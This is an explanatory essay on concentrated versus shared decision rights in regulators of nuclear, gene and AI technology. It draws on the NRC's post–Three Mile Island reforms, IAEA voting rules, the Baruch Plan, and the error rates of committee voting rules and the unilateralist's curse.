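# Concentration of decision rights in institutions governing dangerous technologies

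## What decision rights are and how their concentration is measured

Most countries require permission for work that could do serious harm. A company that wants to run a reactor applies to a nuclear regulator, and a laboratory that wants to plant an engineered crop in an open field applies to a biosafety regulator. Governments are now arguing over who should have similar authority over advanced AI. The authority to approve or refuse may belong to one official, a board that votes, or an industry body supervised by a government agency. The number of people who share it affects how strongly a body enforces its rules, how often it decides wrongly and how much an outsider must spend to sway its decisions.

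### The terms

*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". Under this definition, a person has the right if the state would use its police powers to help carry the action out, whether or not that person deserves it. For a regulator, a decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular decision, such as whether to grant a licence, order a halt or impose a fine.

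One institution seldom holds all the decision rights over a technology. Australia's Gene Technology Regulator, the official who licenses work with genetically modified organisms, can order a licence holder to correct a breach, but only the Federal Court can grant an injunction. A prison term (up to five years for the worst unlicensed work) requires a criminal conviction.

Enforcement covers everything a body does to make people obey the rules and the conditions of their licences: inspecting, ordering corrections, suspending licences and punishing. Capture means that a regulator's decisions come to serve the regulated industry, or another outside party, instead of the public. Capture need not involve bribery, but bribery shows why the problem exists. An official may use a licensing right but, unlike the owner of a machine, may not sell it and keep the money. Jensen and Meckling argue that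 markets, by letting people sell their rights, move those rights to whoever can use them best and give owners a reason to use them well. An organisation that forbids the sale has to achieve both in some other way, with rules about who decides what and a system of rewards and punishments.

Concentration is the degree to which a single person or group holds the decision rights over a matter. Under full concentration, that person or group can decide without anyone else's consent.

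### Why dangerous technologies are a hard case

Nuclear regulators have very few accidents to learn from, unlike restaurant inspectors, who see many kitchens and learn fairly soon which warning signs matter. Each nuclear accident therefore has a very large influence. Within a year of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, President Jimmy Carter could cite three separate studies criticizing the American nuclear regulator. Living organisms pose a further problem because they reproduce, so a regulator who regrets approving a release may be unable to recall them.

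Secrecy makes outside checking difficult, even when there are obvious reasons for it. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects for its diversion to weapons, meets in private unless it decides otherwise. Australia's public record of gene technology licences leaves out confidential commercial information.

The regulated firms also hold most of the expertise. Jensen and Meckling call knowledge "specific" when it is hard to pass from one person to another, and they include scientific knowledge in this category. The recipient has to understand it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics textbook is not enough to make someone a physicist. They also note that after something has gone wrong, it is often clear that one easily shared fact would have changed the decision. But nobody knew beforehand which fact would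 matter, so the expert would have had to pass on a whole body of knowledge, most of it useless for the decision.

An institution can bring knowledge and authority together either by informing the decision-maker or by giving the decision to someone who already has the knowledge. Jensen and Meckling were writing about firms and markets, where the second approach often costs less. For a regulator, that approach means handing authority to the applicants, and the outcome then depends on whether some control system can restrain their self-interest.

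Approving an application and refusing it can both cause harm. Australia issued twelve licences in 2024–25 for the intentional release of modified organisms, according to the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). Six were for field trials of crops, four for clinical trials in humans, one for a trial of a horse vaccine and one for the sale of a puppy vaccine. Refusing a sound application for a clinical trial harms sick people, who rarely know it, whereas the victims of a bad release can usually identify what hurt them. A regulator who worries about blame therefore has a reason to refuse too many applications, while one who worries about the industry's goodwill has a reason to refuse too few.

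### A running example

Suppose a firm has built a risky system, such as an engineered microbe, a reactor design or an AI model, and wants to release it. A licensing body must decide whether to allow the release. Nobody can be certain whether the system is acceptably safe, and most of the test results come from the firm. Once the system is released, the body may be unable to get it back.

The body can err by letting a dangerous system out (a wrongful release) or by blocking a safe one (a wrongful refusal). Its designers can give it one head or, say, five voting members. When should one person make the decision?

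### Three ways to count

People who call an institution "concentrated" may have any of three facts in mind, and the facts can point in different directions.

The consent count is the smallest number of people who must agree before the body takes an action. The solo count is the number of people who can each take the action alone. The dismissal count is the number of people who can each remove those who decide.

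Take the five-member body and suppose that release needs the support of at least *k* members, a *k*-of-*n* rule with *n* = 5. Blocking the release then takes *n* − *k* + 1 members, since that many refusals leave only *k* − 1 supporters. Four possible rules give these results:

| Rule for release | Consents needed to release | People who can release alone | People who can refuse alone |
|---|---|---|---|
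| One administrator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of five members | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Three of five | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A single administrator and a five-member body in which any one member may approve have the same consent count, but a firm applying to the five-member body has five chances to get the one approval it needs. Unanimity is the most dispersed rule in the table for approving a release. It also makes every member a veto player, meaning someone whose consent is required, so any of the five can stop the release alone. It therefore makes little sense to ask how concentrated a body is without naming the action. A designer who wants releases to be hard to approve and easy to stop can require five signatures for approval and one for a stop.

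The dismissal count is the hardest of the three to interpret. An administrator whom a minister can sack at will signs the licence alone, but the minister's wishes influence the decision. If nobody can remove the administrator, the count falls to zero, but power is hardly dispersed then either. Much depends on the permitted grounds for dismissal. Removal protection is a legal rule that an office-holder may be dismissed only for stated causes. *Democratic Oversight*, a text on the design of digital regulators, treats such protection as one of three kinds of independence from the government of the day: leaders whom it cannot remove at will, freedom from its instructions, and a budget that no other agency controls. A regulator can have one without the others, and how much removal protection matters in practice depends on a country's dismissal law.

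Formal models of elections reduce all this to a single number, the winner's power share *ρ*, which ranges from 1/2 (winner and loser have equal power) to 1 (the winner has all the power). This simplifies the algebra but hides the differences shown in the table.

### Four institutional forms

Australia's Gene Technology Regulator is close to a pure case of a single administrator holding a decision right. By law, nobody may direct the Regulator on whether to issue a particular licence or what conditions to attach. The Regulator alone can approve the release of a genetically modified organism, so the solo count for a release is one. The Regulator's office reports that in 2024–25 it issued 44 licences, including twelve for releases, and assessed all 98 reports of possible breaches it received.

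The Regulator may not grant a licence that conflicts with policy principles issued by a council of federal and state ministers. Expert and community committees advise the Regulator but have no vote. The Regulator does not read every application personally. The office gave more than 900 authorisations and approvals of all kinds that year, and the law lets the Regulator delegate to staff, who must follow the Regulator's directions.

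The gene technology scheme starts to move from full government funding to partial funding by users in July 2026, according to OGTR's *Cost Recovery and Sustainable Funding of the Gene Technology Regulatory Scheme* (2026). Users will pay fees for licence applications and facility certifications, but pure research is exempt from the application fee. Fees shift some of a regulator's dependence from the treasury to applicants. The government is also raising its own contribution, so the shift looks modest.

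The United States gives civil nuclear licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under *Establishment and transfers* in the U.S. Code, the NRC has five members who serve five-year terms, no more than three of them from one political party. Each member has one vote, three members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. A decision therefore needs three votes when all five members attend, but only two when three attend. The President may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but needs no such grounds to take away a member's chairmanship.

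In an emergency at a particular plant, the consent count drops to one. A reorganisation plan that Carter sent to Congress in 1980 lets the chairman declare the emergency, issue orders and direct the response alone. The chairman must follow the commission's policy guidelines and report fully to it afterwards. In his message to Congress, printed with the statute in the U.S. Code, Carter wrote that experience had shown the commission as a whole could not deal quickly with emergencies or speak to the public with one voice. He was arguing for his own plan, but the studies he cited had also found confusion about who was in charge. The full commission kept control of policy, rule-making and the adjudication of cases, which Carter thought needed collective deliberation.

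Decision rights can also be concentrated in a commission's chair when all members have equal votes. *Commission Chairs* (Phillips, 2023) examined every commission in the federal executive branch and found that most have what Phillips calls a strong chair, who directs the staff and decides which items come to a vote. The other members have any statutory power to restrain the chair in fewer than one in five commissions.

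Phillips opens with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits. In December 2021 the Democrats on its board, who outnumbered the Republican chair, Jelena McWilliams, by three to one, tried to publish a request for information. The staff answered to her, and the agency's general counsel refused to publish it. The majority could vote down her proposals but could not advance its own. The blockade was short because McWilliams announced her resignation on the last day of that month, and Phillips thinks that pressure from Congress and the threat of litigation probably contributed. While it lasted, the board could in practice act only with a majority that included the chair. In the running example, a chair with that control over the agenda could not release the system alone, but could keep it off the market or keep a halt order from reaching a vote.

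A **self-regulatory organisation** is a body that an industry funds and partly runs to make and enforce rules for itself, usually under a government supervisor. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private corporation that oversees American brokerage firms and is funded largely by their fees. It writes rules, examines firms, fines them and can bar people from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it, approves its significant rule changes and hears appeals against its penalties.

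This arrangement moves authority towards the people who have the knowledge and adds a system to control them. The number of bodies that must consent depends on the action. A significant new rule needs the consent of two bodies in sequence, but FINRA can open a disciplinary case by itself, and the supervisor becomes involved later if somebody appeals. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators created a partly similar arrangement, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It evaluates its members' plants, but the NRC kept the right to license them.

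The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 member states and, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors*, approves safeguards agreements (the terms on which inspectors check that nuclear material stays in civil use) and the publication of safety standards. It also appoints the Director General, subject to the approval of the General Conference, where every member state has a seat, but it cannot close a reactor.

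Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, each governor has one vote, and a quorum is two-thirds of the governors, or 24. Most questions are decided by a simple majority of those voting, but the budget and the choice of Director General need two-thirds. If every seat is filled and everyone votes, an ordinary decision takes 18 votes and the budget takes 24. With a bare quorum, those numbers fall to 13 and 16, and abstentions can lower them further because they don't count as votes. A tie defeats the proposal. Each state names its own governor, so a government can recall only its own representative, and no outsider can dismiss the whole board as a president might dismiss a commission.

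States have argued over Board seats from the start. The outgoing Board designates some members each year, and the General Conference elects the others. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the history of this arrangement through the Agency's archives. Most of the twelve governments that drafted the statute in 1956 agreed that some seats should go to the leading contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material. Belgium, then a major producer of raw nuclear material, claimed representation for producers as a right. India's delegate warned that a few industrially advanced countries would dominate the Board and create a colonial situation for the atomic age. The dispute is an example of the problem of specific knowledge at the scale of states, since the countries that understood the technology best also had the most to gain from lenient rules. Member states adopted an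 enlargement of the Board in 1999, but it had not entered into force as of September 2026 (Mayhew, 2026).

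## How concentrated authority strengthens enforcement

Suppose the firm in the running example gets its licence, and an inspector later finds it running the system outside the permitted limits. A single administrator can read the file and order a halt, a fine or both that afternoon. On a five-member commission with majority voting, a member who wants the order has to persuade two others while the system keeps running. One of them might insist on a warning letter instead of a halt, or on halving the fine. If the commission never issues the order, all five members share the blame, and outsiders can hardly tell who was responsible.

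A single head can therefore be expected to act sooner, keep the sanction intact and answer for any failure to act. Some of these claims are much weaker than they sound.

### Decision costs and veto players

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated the choice of a voting rule, or of *k* in a *k*-of-*n* rule, as an economic problem. Decision costs, the time and effort people spend reaching agreement, rise with *k*. They rise steeply near unanimity because the last holdouts know they are needed and can demand something in return. External costs are the harm a person expects from group decisions made against his wishes. These fall as *k* rises and reach zero at unanimity, when everyone can block whatever would hurt them. The best rule is the *k* that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

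A low *k*, the number of members who must agree, suits decisions where agreement takes a lot of time and effort to reach and a mistaken action does limited harm. An order to shut a reactor for a week may qualify, while a licence to release an organism that nobody can recall does not. Buchanan and Tullock's external costs cover only harm from the group's actions, but a regulator can also hurt people by failing to act. Counting the expected harm from late halts, which grows with *k*, lowers the best *k* for a halt further.

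In the model, when *k* = 1, any member can act for the whole group. This differs somewhat from having a single administrator, where the decision depends on what one person knows and wants.

*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, focuses on what veto holders want and examines which changes to the status quo all of them would accept. Adding a veto player can shrink that set of changes or leave it the same, but cannot enlarge it. The effect depends on how much the players' preferences differ. A new player whose preferences fall between those of the existing players blocks nothing that they would not already have blocked. In a 1979 letter, the NRC made a similar point about its own members, saying that the more their backgrounds and perspectives differ, the harder it is for them to agree quickly.

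In a hypothetical case, five commissioners must decide how much to fine a firm that has broken its licence and has so far paid nothing. Their preferred fines are $20,000, $60,000, $100,000, $140,000 and $180,000, and each prefers whichever outcome is closer to his or her own figure. If all five must agree, the fine can be at most $40,000. The most lenient member rejects anything higher because a fine of zero is then closer to the $20,000 he or she wants, while the other four prefer $40,000 to nothing. Under majority rule, with members free to propose amendments, the fine settles at $100,000 because a majority prefers it to any other figure.

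If one of the five commissioners, chosen at random, replaced the commission, the fine would average $100,000, the same amount the majority would have imposed, but it could be anywhere from $20,000 to $180,000. Moving from unanimity to majority rule raised the fine to at least two and a half times its old level, while moving from majority rule to a single administrator only makes it depend on who is appointed. If a single administrator is a tougher enforcer than a majority-rule commission, it must be for reasons this arithmetic leaves out, such as speed, clear responsibility or control of the staff.

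### Three Mile Island and the plan to abolish a commission

The NRC was a majority-rule commission at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. President Carter appointed an inquiry under John Kemeny, and its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* said that the NRC's five commissioners had largely isolated themselves from running the agency. They had delegated most licensing appeals to a board and ruled on about a quarter of licensing decisions themselves, which the inquiry considered a misleadingly high figure. The offices below them shared little information with each other.

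One episode shows the harm this did. In 1978 an inspector tried to warn about an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had shut off the emergency injection of cooling water. He made no progress for about five months, so he went directly to two commissioners, who thought the matter serious enough to pursue. But he met with them only a week before the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators made much the same mistake.

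Penalties were also weak. Kemeny's inquiry cited government auditors who had found that the NRC treated continuing violations as a single one, took too long to impose fines and sometimes reduced them to spare a licensee financial hardship. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a review by Congress's General Accounting Office, added that the NRC had sometimes replaced proposed fines with lesser sanctions or deliberately kept the amounts low. The Kemeny findings place the problem in the inspection and enforcement office, among staff who dealt with the utilities. They do not describe commissioners trading votes, although the weak penalties resemble the bargaining away of sanctions that the theory predicts. A single head would have fixed the problem only by managing that office better.

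The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the five-member body with a single administrator from outside the agency. The President would appoint the administrator, with the Senate's consent, to a long term that did not coincide with the President's own, and could dismiss the administrator at any time. The proposal put one person in charge of managing the agency but left some authority with others. A board would hear appeals over licence applications, and the administrator could not review its rulings. An oversight committee of up to 15 people would watch both the agency and the industry, and the existing committee of outside safety experts would gain the right to intervene in licensing hearings.

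GAO took a middle position between a commission and a single administrator. It called the NRC's record slow, indecisive and cautious, and blamed this partly on the commission form but "to a large extent" on the individual commissioners, who had set no measurable goals and had left policy to the staff. GAO thought a single administrator would be best at setting goals and settling issues on time, but that policy would change abruptly whenever the administrator changed. It thought a commission's staggered terms made policy change more gradual, and that several people with different perspectives would deliberate better. GAO also considered splitting the agency into a commission for policy and a single-headed body for daily regulation. Some of the people it consulted were interested, while others were convinced this would create one agency too many. GAO drew on 50 earlier reports and new audit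 work, but it described its comparison of the organisational forms as limited, and it had no single-headed nuclear regulator to compare with the NRC.

In *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions*, Carter (1979) said that he agreed fully with the letter and spirit of Kemeny's recommendations, but he rejected the main structural one and kept the commission. He instead promised a stronger chairman, chosen from outside the agency and able to act for the commission in an emergency. The White House's *Message of the President* (1980) made the case for collective deliberation, but also argued that the public should be able to hold one person accountable for managing the agency. It quoted a study commissioned by the NRC, which had found five equal commissioners dealing separately with office directors who ran "independent fiefdoms".

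The same speech of December 1979 also shows a danger in the Kemeny proposal that Carter did not mention. The NRC had stopped issuing new licences while it tightened its safety rules. Carter endorsed the pause but urged the agency to finish the work within six months, because he wanted new plants to replace foreign oil. The commissioners of an independent agency could treat that as advice, but an administrator whom Carter could sack at will would have had to take it more seriously.

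In *Statement of J. Dexter Peach*, Peach (1980) told a Senate committee on GAO's behalf that most of the commissioners opposed the plan for a strong chairman and wanted a strong executive director to manage the agency instead. They objected that the chairman alone would nominate candidates for key posts and would appoint most of the senior directors without a vote. Several also feared that a chairman could keep information from them. Peach thought the complaint about appointments was valid, but he answered the one about information by saying that someone could withhold documents under any structure and that reasonable people should be able to work it out.

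Carter (1980) then made some concessions in *Amendments to Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, which required the chairman to delegate staff appointments and daily administration to the executive director, who would still report to the chairman. The final text of the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) also requires the commission's approval for the choice of executive director and main technical directors, and allows any commissioner to propose removing them. On 30 May 1980, the House voted down a resolution to block the plan.

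The 1980 change affected who directed the people who prepared cases against nuclear operators. Outside an emergency, punishing an operator still took as many votes as before, and the chairman could not do it alone. The commission kept the power to issue orders, and a majority can decide whether a doubtful matter falls within the commission's remit. Peach pointed out that the commission therefore kept the authority to suspend or revoke a licence and to impose a fine.

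Until 1980, the law barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from delegating its emergency authority to one member. That authority then passed to the chairman, who can use it in emergencies involving a particular facility or particular materials that the NRC regulates, and can delegate it to another commissioner or to the staff. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and reports by Chairman*, the chairman must notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within a day of starting to use the powers, and explain the circumstances. The adjusted version of Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning supports a similar arrangement, in which one person can order a stop and colleagues check the decision afterwards.

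Three decades later, commissioners again worried about the information they received. Gregory Jaczko, the NRC's chairman, directed its response to the Fukushima accident in 2011, and critics disputed whether his emergency powers covered reactors in Japan that the NRC did not license. That October, all four of his colleagues, two from each party, wrote to the White House accusing him, among other things, of ordering staff to withhold or alter information meant for the commission. He rejected the accusations and announced his resignation in May 2012. Japan replaced its discredited regulator with a five-member commission.

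Phillips gives reason to think that the trouble was not unique to Jaczko. Congress began strengthening commission chairs in 1950, after an official review in 1949 criticized how commissions did executive work. Congress expected chairs to manage the commissions while majorities made the decisions, but control over staff and agendas gave chairs influence over decisions too. At the Federal Communications Commission, one study that Phillips cites found that the chair dissented, even in part, or concurred separately in only 119 of 9,279 orders. A strong chair can also use the position to do less. James Miller, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission in the 1980s, disliked making policy through general rules and was able to stall them.

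### The Baruch Plan and the veto over punishment

Domestic reformers can change a voting rule by passing a law, but in 1946 the United States tried to remove a veto that other states held. A committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, had proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American plan to the United Nations, added a demand that violators be certain to face punishment. He told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

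Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block enforcement, including against itself, so nobody could lawfully punish the states most able to build a bomb. Baruch's proposal would have prevented a violator from protecting itself with a veto.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a rival proposal that banned atomic weapons and destroyed existing ones first, and kept the veto. Only the United States had atomic weapons, and Baruch's plan would have let it keep them until the controls were working. America's allies and friends also held most of the votes, so without the veto the Soviet Union could have been punished by a majority it expected to lose to every time. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, its external costs under the new rule would have been enormous. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb, and Baruch's plan would have let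 in foreign inspectors who could find it.

The UN commission approved the American proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Removing a veto requires its holders' agreement, and those who expect the new rule to bind them have the most reason to refuse. Moscow had other objections, so dropping the clause that removed the veto would probably not have saved the plan. Acheson thought that the threat of punishment added nothing to the treaty and made a Soviet refusal almost certain. Punishing a great power meant going to war with it, and changing the voting rule did not make countries more willing to do that.

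### Are groups slow?

All of this assumes that a group takes longer to decide than one person. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, and John Morgan tested that assumption with Princeton students in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005).

In the first experiment, a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that began half red and half blue. Without warning, the mix changed to 70 per cent of one colour. Players had to identify when the change had happened and in which direction, and they lost points by waiting for more draws. In the second experiment, students set interest rates in a simulated economy. Government spending changed sharply at an unknown moment, and the players tried to keep unemployment near 5 per cent and inflation near 2 per cent. They lost points each time they changed the interest rate. Students played both games alone and in groups of five, which decided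 sometimes by majority and sometimes unanimously.

The groups were no slower than individuals. In the interest-rate game, groups waited about 2.3 periods after the shock before acting and individuals waited about 2.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Requiring unanimity did not slow the groups down either. Groups also scored slightly higher, with about 88 points out of 100 against 85 in the interest-rate game and 87 against 84 in the urn game.

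That result counts against the view that committees are inherently slow, but it doesn't rule out that the NRC's structure delays enforcement. Blinder and Morgan measured delay in draws and simulated quarters, which show how much evidence people wanted before they acted. They did not count the hours of discussion or the weeks it can take to get an item onto an agenda. Their students also all wanted the same thing, and none had a constituency, a party or ties to a utility. In Tsebelis's theory, five veto players with identical preferences block no more than one does, so it would predict the lack of delay under unanimity. The experiments suggest that pooling opinions adds little delay, but they don't show how much delay arises when members want different things, which is when fines shrink.

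*Leadership in Groups* (2008), a follow-up by the same two economists, is closer to Carter's remedy because it compared groups given a designated leader with groups left without one. The groups with leaders did no better. However, the leaders in the experiment had no staff to direct, and directing staff was the chairman's main duty under the 1980 plan.

### Single-headed agencies and commissions compared

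Comparing how single-director agencies and multimember commissions enforce their rules would test the question directly, but no study appears to have isolated the effect. Legal scholars have debated it at length. Ganesh Sitaraman and Ariel Dobkin, for example, criticize commissions in *The Choice Between Single Director Agencies and Multimember Commissions* (2019). But most of the debate relies on institutional logic and examples, and Phillips would add that it often treats commissioners as equals when on most commissions they are not.

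Two American agencies police mergers under antitrust law: the Federal Trade Commission, which is run by a group of commissioners, and a division of the Justice Department, which has one head. They split the work largely by industry, and only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases, so a difference in their records could come from their caseloads or legal powers as easily as from the number of people in charge.

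Observing one agency before and after a change of form would give better evidence, but legislators tend to reorganise regulators after disasters and to change many things at once. In 2008, during a housing crash, Congress replaced the five-member Federal Housing Finance Board with an agency under a single director, and gave the new agency wider powers in the same act. The NRC's 1980 reform is hard to interpret for the same reason. If nuclear fines rose afterwards, the cause could have been the stronger chairman or alarm over the Three Mile Island accident.

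### What one head cannot supply

A single administrator can order a plant to shut down quickly, but still needs someone to notice that it should. Much of what went wrong before Three Mile Island would have gone wrong under a single administrator too. Shortly before the accident, the NRC's principal inspector for the damaged reactor completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its employees, without examining any equipment. The Kemeny Commission also cited a 1978 survey in which most inspectors said that their procedures were unclear and gave too little technical guidance.

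The NRC got much of its information from the firms it regulated. Utilities had to report and evaluate important incidents, but they had reason to withhold information because a frank report could lead to stricter and more expensive rules. The NRC made little effort to review the reports systematically and relied on individual employees to remember earlier events and spot patterns. Replacing the five commissioners with one would not improve this review unless that commissioner hired people to read the reports.

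Legal powers are the clearest limit on how much concentrated authority can strengthen enforcement. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC proposed to fine the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, $155,000. According to Time's *Energy*, that was the most the law allowed, so neither a more forceful chairman nor a sole administrator could have proposed a larger fine. In June 1980, Congress passed a separate statute that raised the maximum for a single violation from $5,000 to $100,000.

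## How voting and veto rules change the rate of wrong decisions

Fast, heavy enforcement helps only if the body picks the right targets. An administrator who halts a safe system in an afternoon does harm sooner than a commission could. A body's voting rule partly determines how often it gets such decisions wrong, and the effect is easy to calculate if members err independently.

### The arithmetic of *k*-of-*n* rules

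Suppose three members of the licensing body review the firm's system and vote on its release. They all want to release safe systems and block dangerous ones, but each of them misjudges 10 per cent of cases of either kind. If each member votes for release with probability *p*, the probability that at least *k* of *n* members do so is

P = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*,

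where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. For a dangerous system, *p* is 0.1. A two-of-three majority releases it if exactly two members err (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) or all three do (0.1³ = 0.001), which makes 2.8 per cent. For a safe system, *p* is 0.9 and the rate of wrongful refusal is 1 − P.

| Rule for release | Dangerous systems released | Safe systems refused |
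|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The majority makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single member. Unanimity almost eliminates wrongful releases, but it blocks more than a quarter of the safe systems. With the number of members fixed, changing *k* can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

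Adding members can reduce both kinds of error. A three-of-five majority errs in about 0.9 per cent of cases in each direction. On these assumptions, if two of the NRC's five members were absent, two votes out of three would decide and the error rate would more than triple.

All these figures assume that members err independently, which is false if, for example, the same person or body appointed them all or the industry has captured them all. Honest members can also err together because they read the same test results. If the firm's tests miss the fault in 5 per cent of dangerous systems, and every member approves those systems, no voting rule can reduce wrongful releases below 5 per cent of dangerous systems.

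### Hierarchies, polyarchies and the best *k*

Economists worked out much of how approval rules affect error rates while studying how firms choose projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared hierarchies with polyarchies. In a two-level hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if the lower office and then the higher office approve it. In a polyarchy of two offices, either can approve a project, even one the other has rejected. If each office has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging any system, independently of the other, the hierarchy releases 1 per cent of dangerous systems and refuses 19 per cent of safe ones, while the polyarchy releases 19 per cent of dangerous systems and refuses 1 per cent of safe ones.

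Two years later, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to committees and asked which *k* is best. Their answer depends on the quality of the applications and on what each mistake costs, which they combine in one number:

β = (1 − α)z₂ / αz₁.

Here α is the share of applications that are safe, z₁ is the benefit of releasing a safe system and z₂ is the harm from releasing a dangerous one. When β is 1, approving every application would do as much good as harm, and majority rule is best if members are equally likely to make either kind of error. A higher β favours a larger *k*.

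In the running example, each vote for release multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), and each vote against divides them by nine. A two-to-one vote for release therefore multiplies the odds by nine, which justifies release if β is below 9. A unanimous vote for release multiplies them by 729, so unanimity is the best rule for three members when β is between 9 and 729. Above 729, the body should refuse everything, because even three approvals don't raise the odds enough to justify release.

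Suppose half of all applications are dangerous and a wrongful release does 100 times as much harm as a good release does good (β = 100). A three-member body should then require unanimity, but a five-member body should require only four votes. The five-member body would release 0.05 per cent of dangerous systems and refuse 8.1 per cent of safe ones, and both rates are lower than under three-member unanimity. Sah and Stiglitz prove that, in general, a larger committee should require more approvals, but the required number should grow more slowly than the committee.

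The improvement requires two more reviews of every application. Sah and Stiglitz treat this extra work as central, because if reviews took no effort, a body could keep adding members until it made practically no mistakes. Reviewing in sequence saves some of the work. A three-level hierarchy makes the same decisions as a three-member committee that requires unanimity, but it stops at the first refusal. It needs an average of 1.1 reviews for a dangerous system and 2.7 for a safe one, while the committee always needs three. A hierarchy therefore saves the most work for a regulator that receives mostly bad applications.

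These models assume that members share a goal and report only yes or no, so members cannot explain their concerns to each other or bargain over votes. The models are therefore a poor description of the NRC's disputes over fines, but a reasonable description of experts who file separate opinions.

### The unilateralist's curse

A polyarchy can exist without anyone having designed it. If twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, and no treaty stops them, any one of them may act even if the other nineteen decide against it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to introduce the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, someone will take it too often, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic.

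In their model, *N* agents consider an initiative whose true value to everyone is *V*. Each agent sees *V* plus a random error and acts if the result is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, which are symmetric around zero, one agent stays out with probability *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one acts is therefore

1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

If agents' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and an initiative is harmful by the same amount (*V* = −1), a lone agent goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four agents and 58 per cent with five.

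The model's wrong decisions come from using the highest of several estimates when the average would be much more accurate. They occur even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Bostrom and colleagues cite the introduction of European rabbits to Australia as a real case. Many people could have released wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859, thinking they could do little harm, and they became the country's most reviled pest. The case illustrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence for it, because nobody knows how many other landowners considered importing rabbits and decided against it.

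### Proposed remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a general remedy. Under this principle, people in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways to do this. The simplest is to share information and talk, but that can fail if the participants don't know who the others are or if the information is itself dangerous.

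An agent acting on its own can also correct for the curse by asking how good the initiative would look if everyone else had judged it harmful. If values and errors are normally distributed, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, each of two agents only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. Few people could do this calculation, and it requires guessing how many others could act.

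In the remaining approach, people keep their opinions but defer when they act. They might obey an existing law, hold a majority vote or act as they think a majority would vote. Letting one person decide, whether an administrator or even the tallest member of the group, removes the bias because only that person's errors then matter. In simulations with five agents, majority voting did almost as well as perfectly informed agents would.

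American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

National regulators solve the problem only inside their own borders. If each country defers to its own licensing body, a firm can look for the most lenient one, and for an organism that spreads across borders, one country's approval is again enough. A vote among countries would raise the question of who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that counting only those able to act leaves out anyone who considered the idea years ago, thought it dangerous and never built the capability.

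### Would sensible people fall for it?

The model assumes that people act on their own estimates without considering what the others' inaction implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay applying Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 analysis of jury voting, objects that rational people would take this into account. A member's choice matters only if nobody else permits the release, so each member should decide as if all the others had declined.

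Under the rule that any one of three may permit, a member in the running example who thinks the system is safe starts out 90 per cent confident, assuming half of all systems are dangerous. If the other two have judged it dangerous, the chance that it is safe falls to 10 per cent. But it can't be right for every member to always stay silent, because silence would then carry no information and each member should go back to trusting his or her own view.

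If the two errors are equally bad, the stable outcome is for each member who thinks the system is safe to permit it about 77 per cent of the time. The three members then release 21 per cent of dangerous systems instead of 27, and refuse 2.9 per cent of safe ones instead of 0.1. This is an improvement, but a majority vote errs only 2.8 per cent of the time in either direction. The essay also concludes that rational unilateralists do far better by voting. Its objection weakens the claim that more actors always mean more disasters, but not the case for shared decisions.

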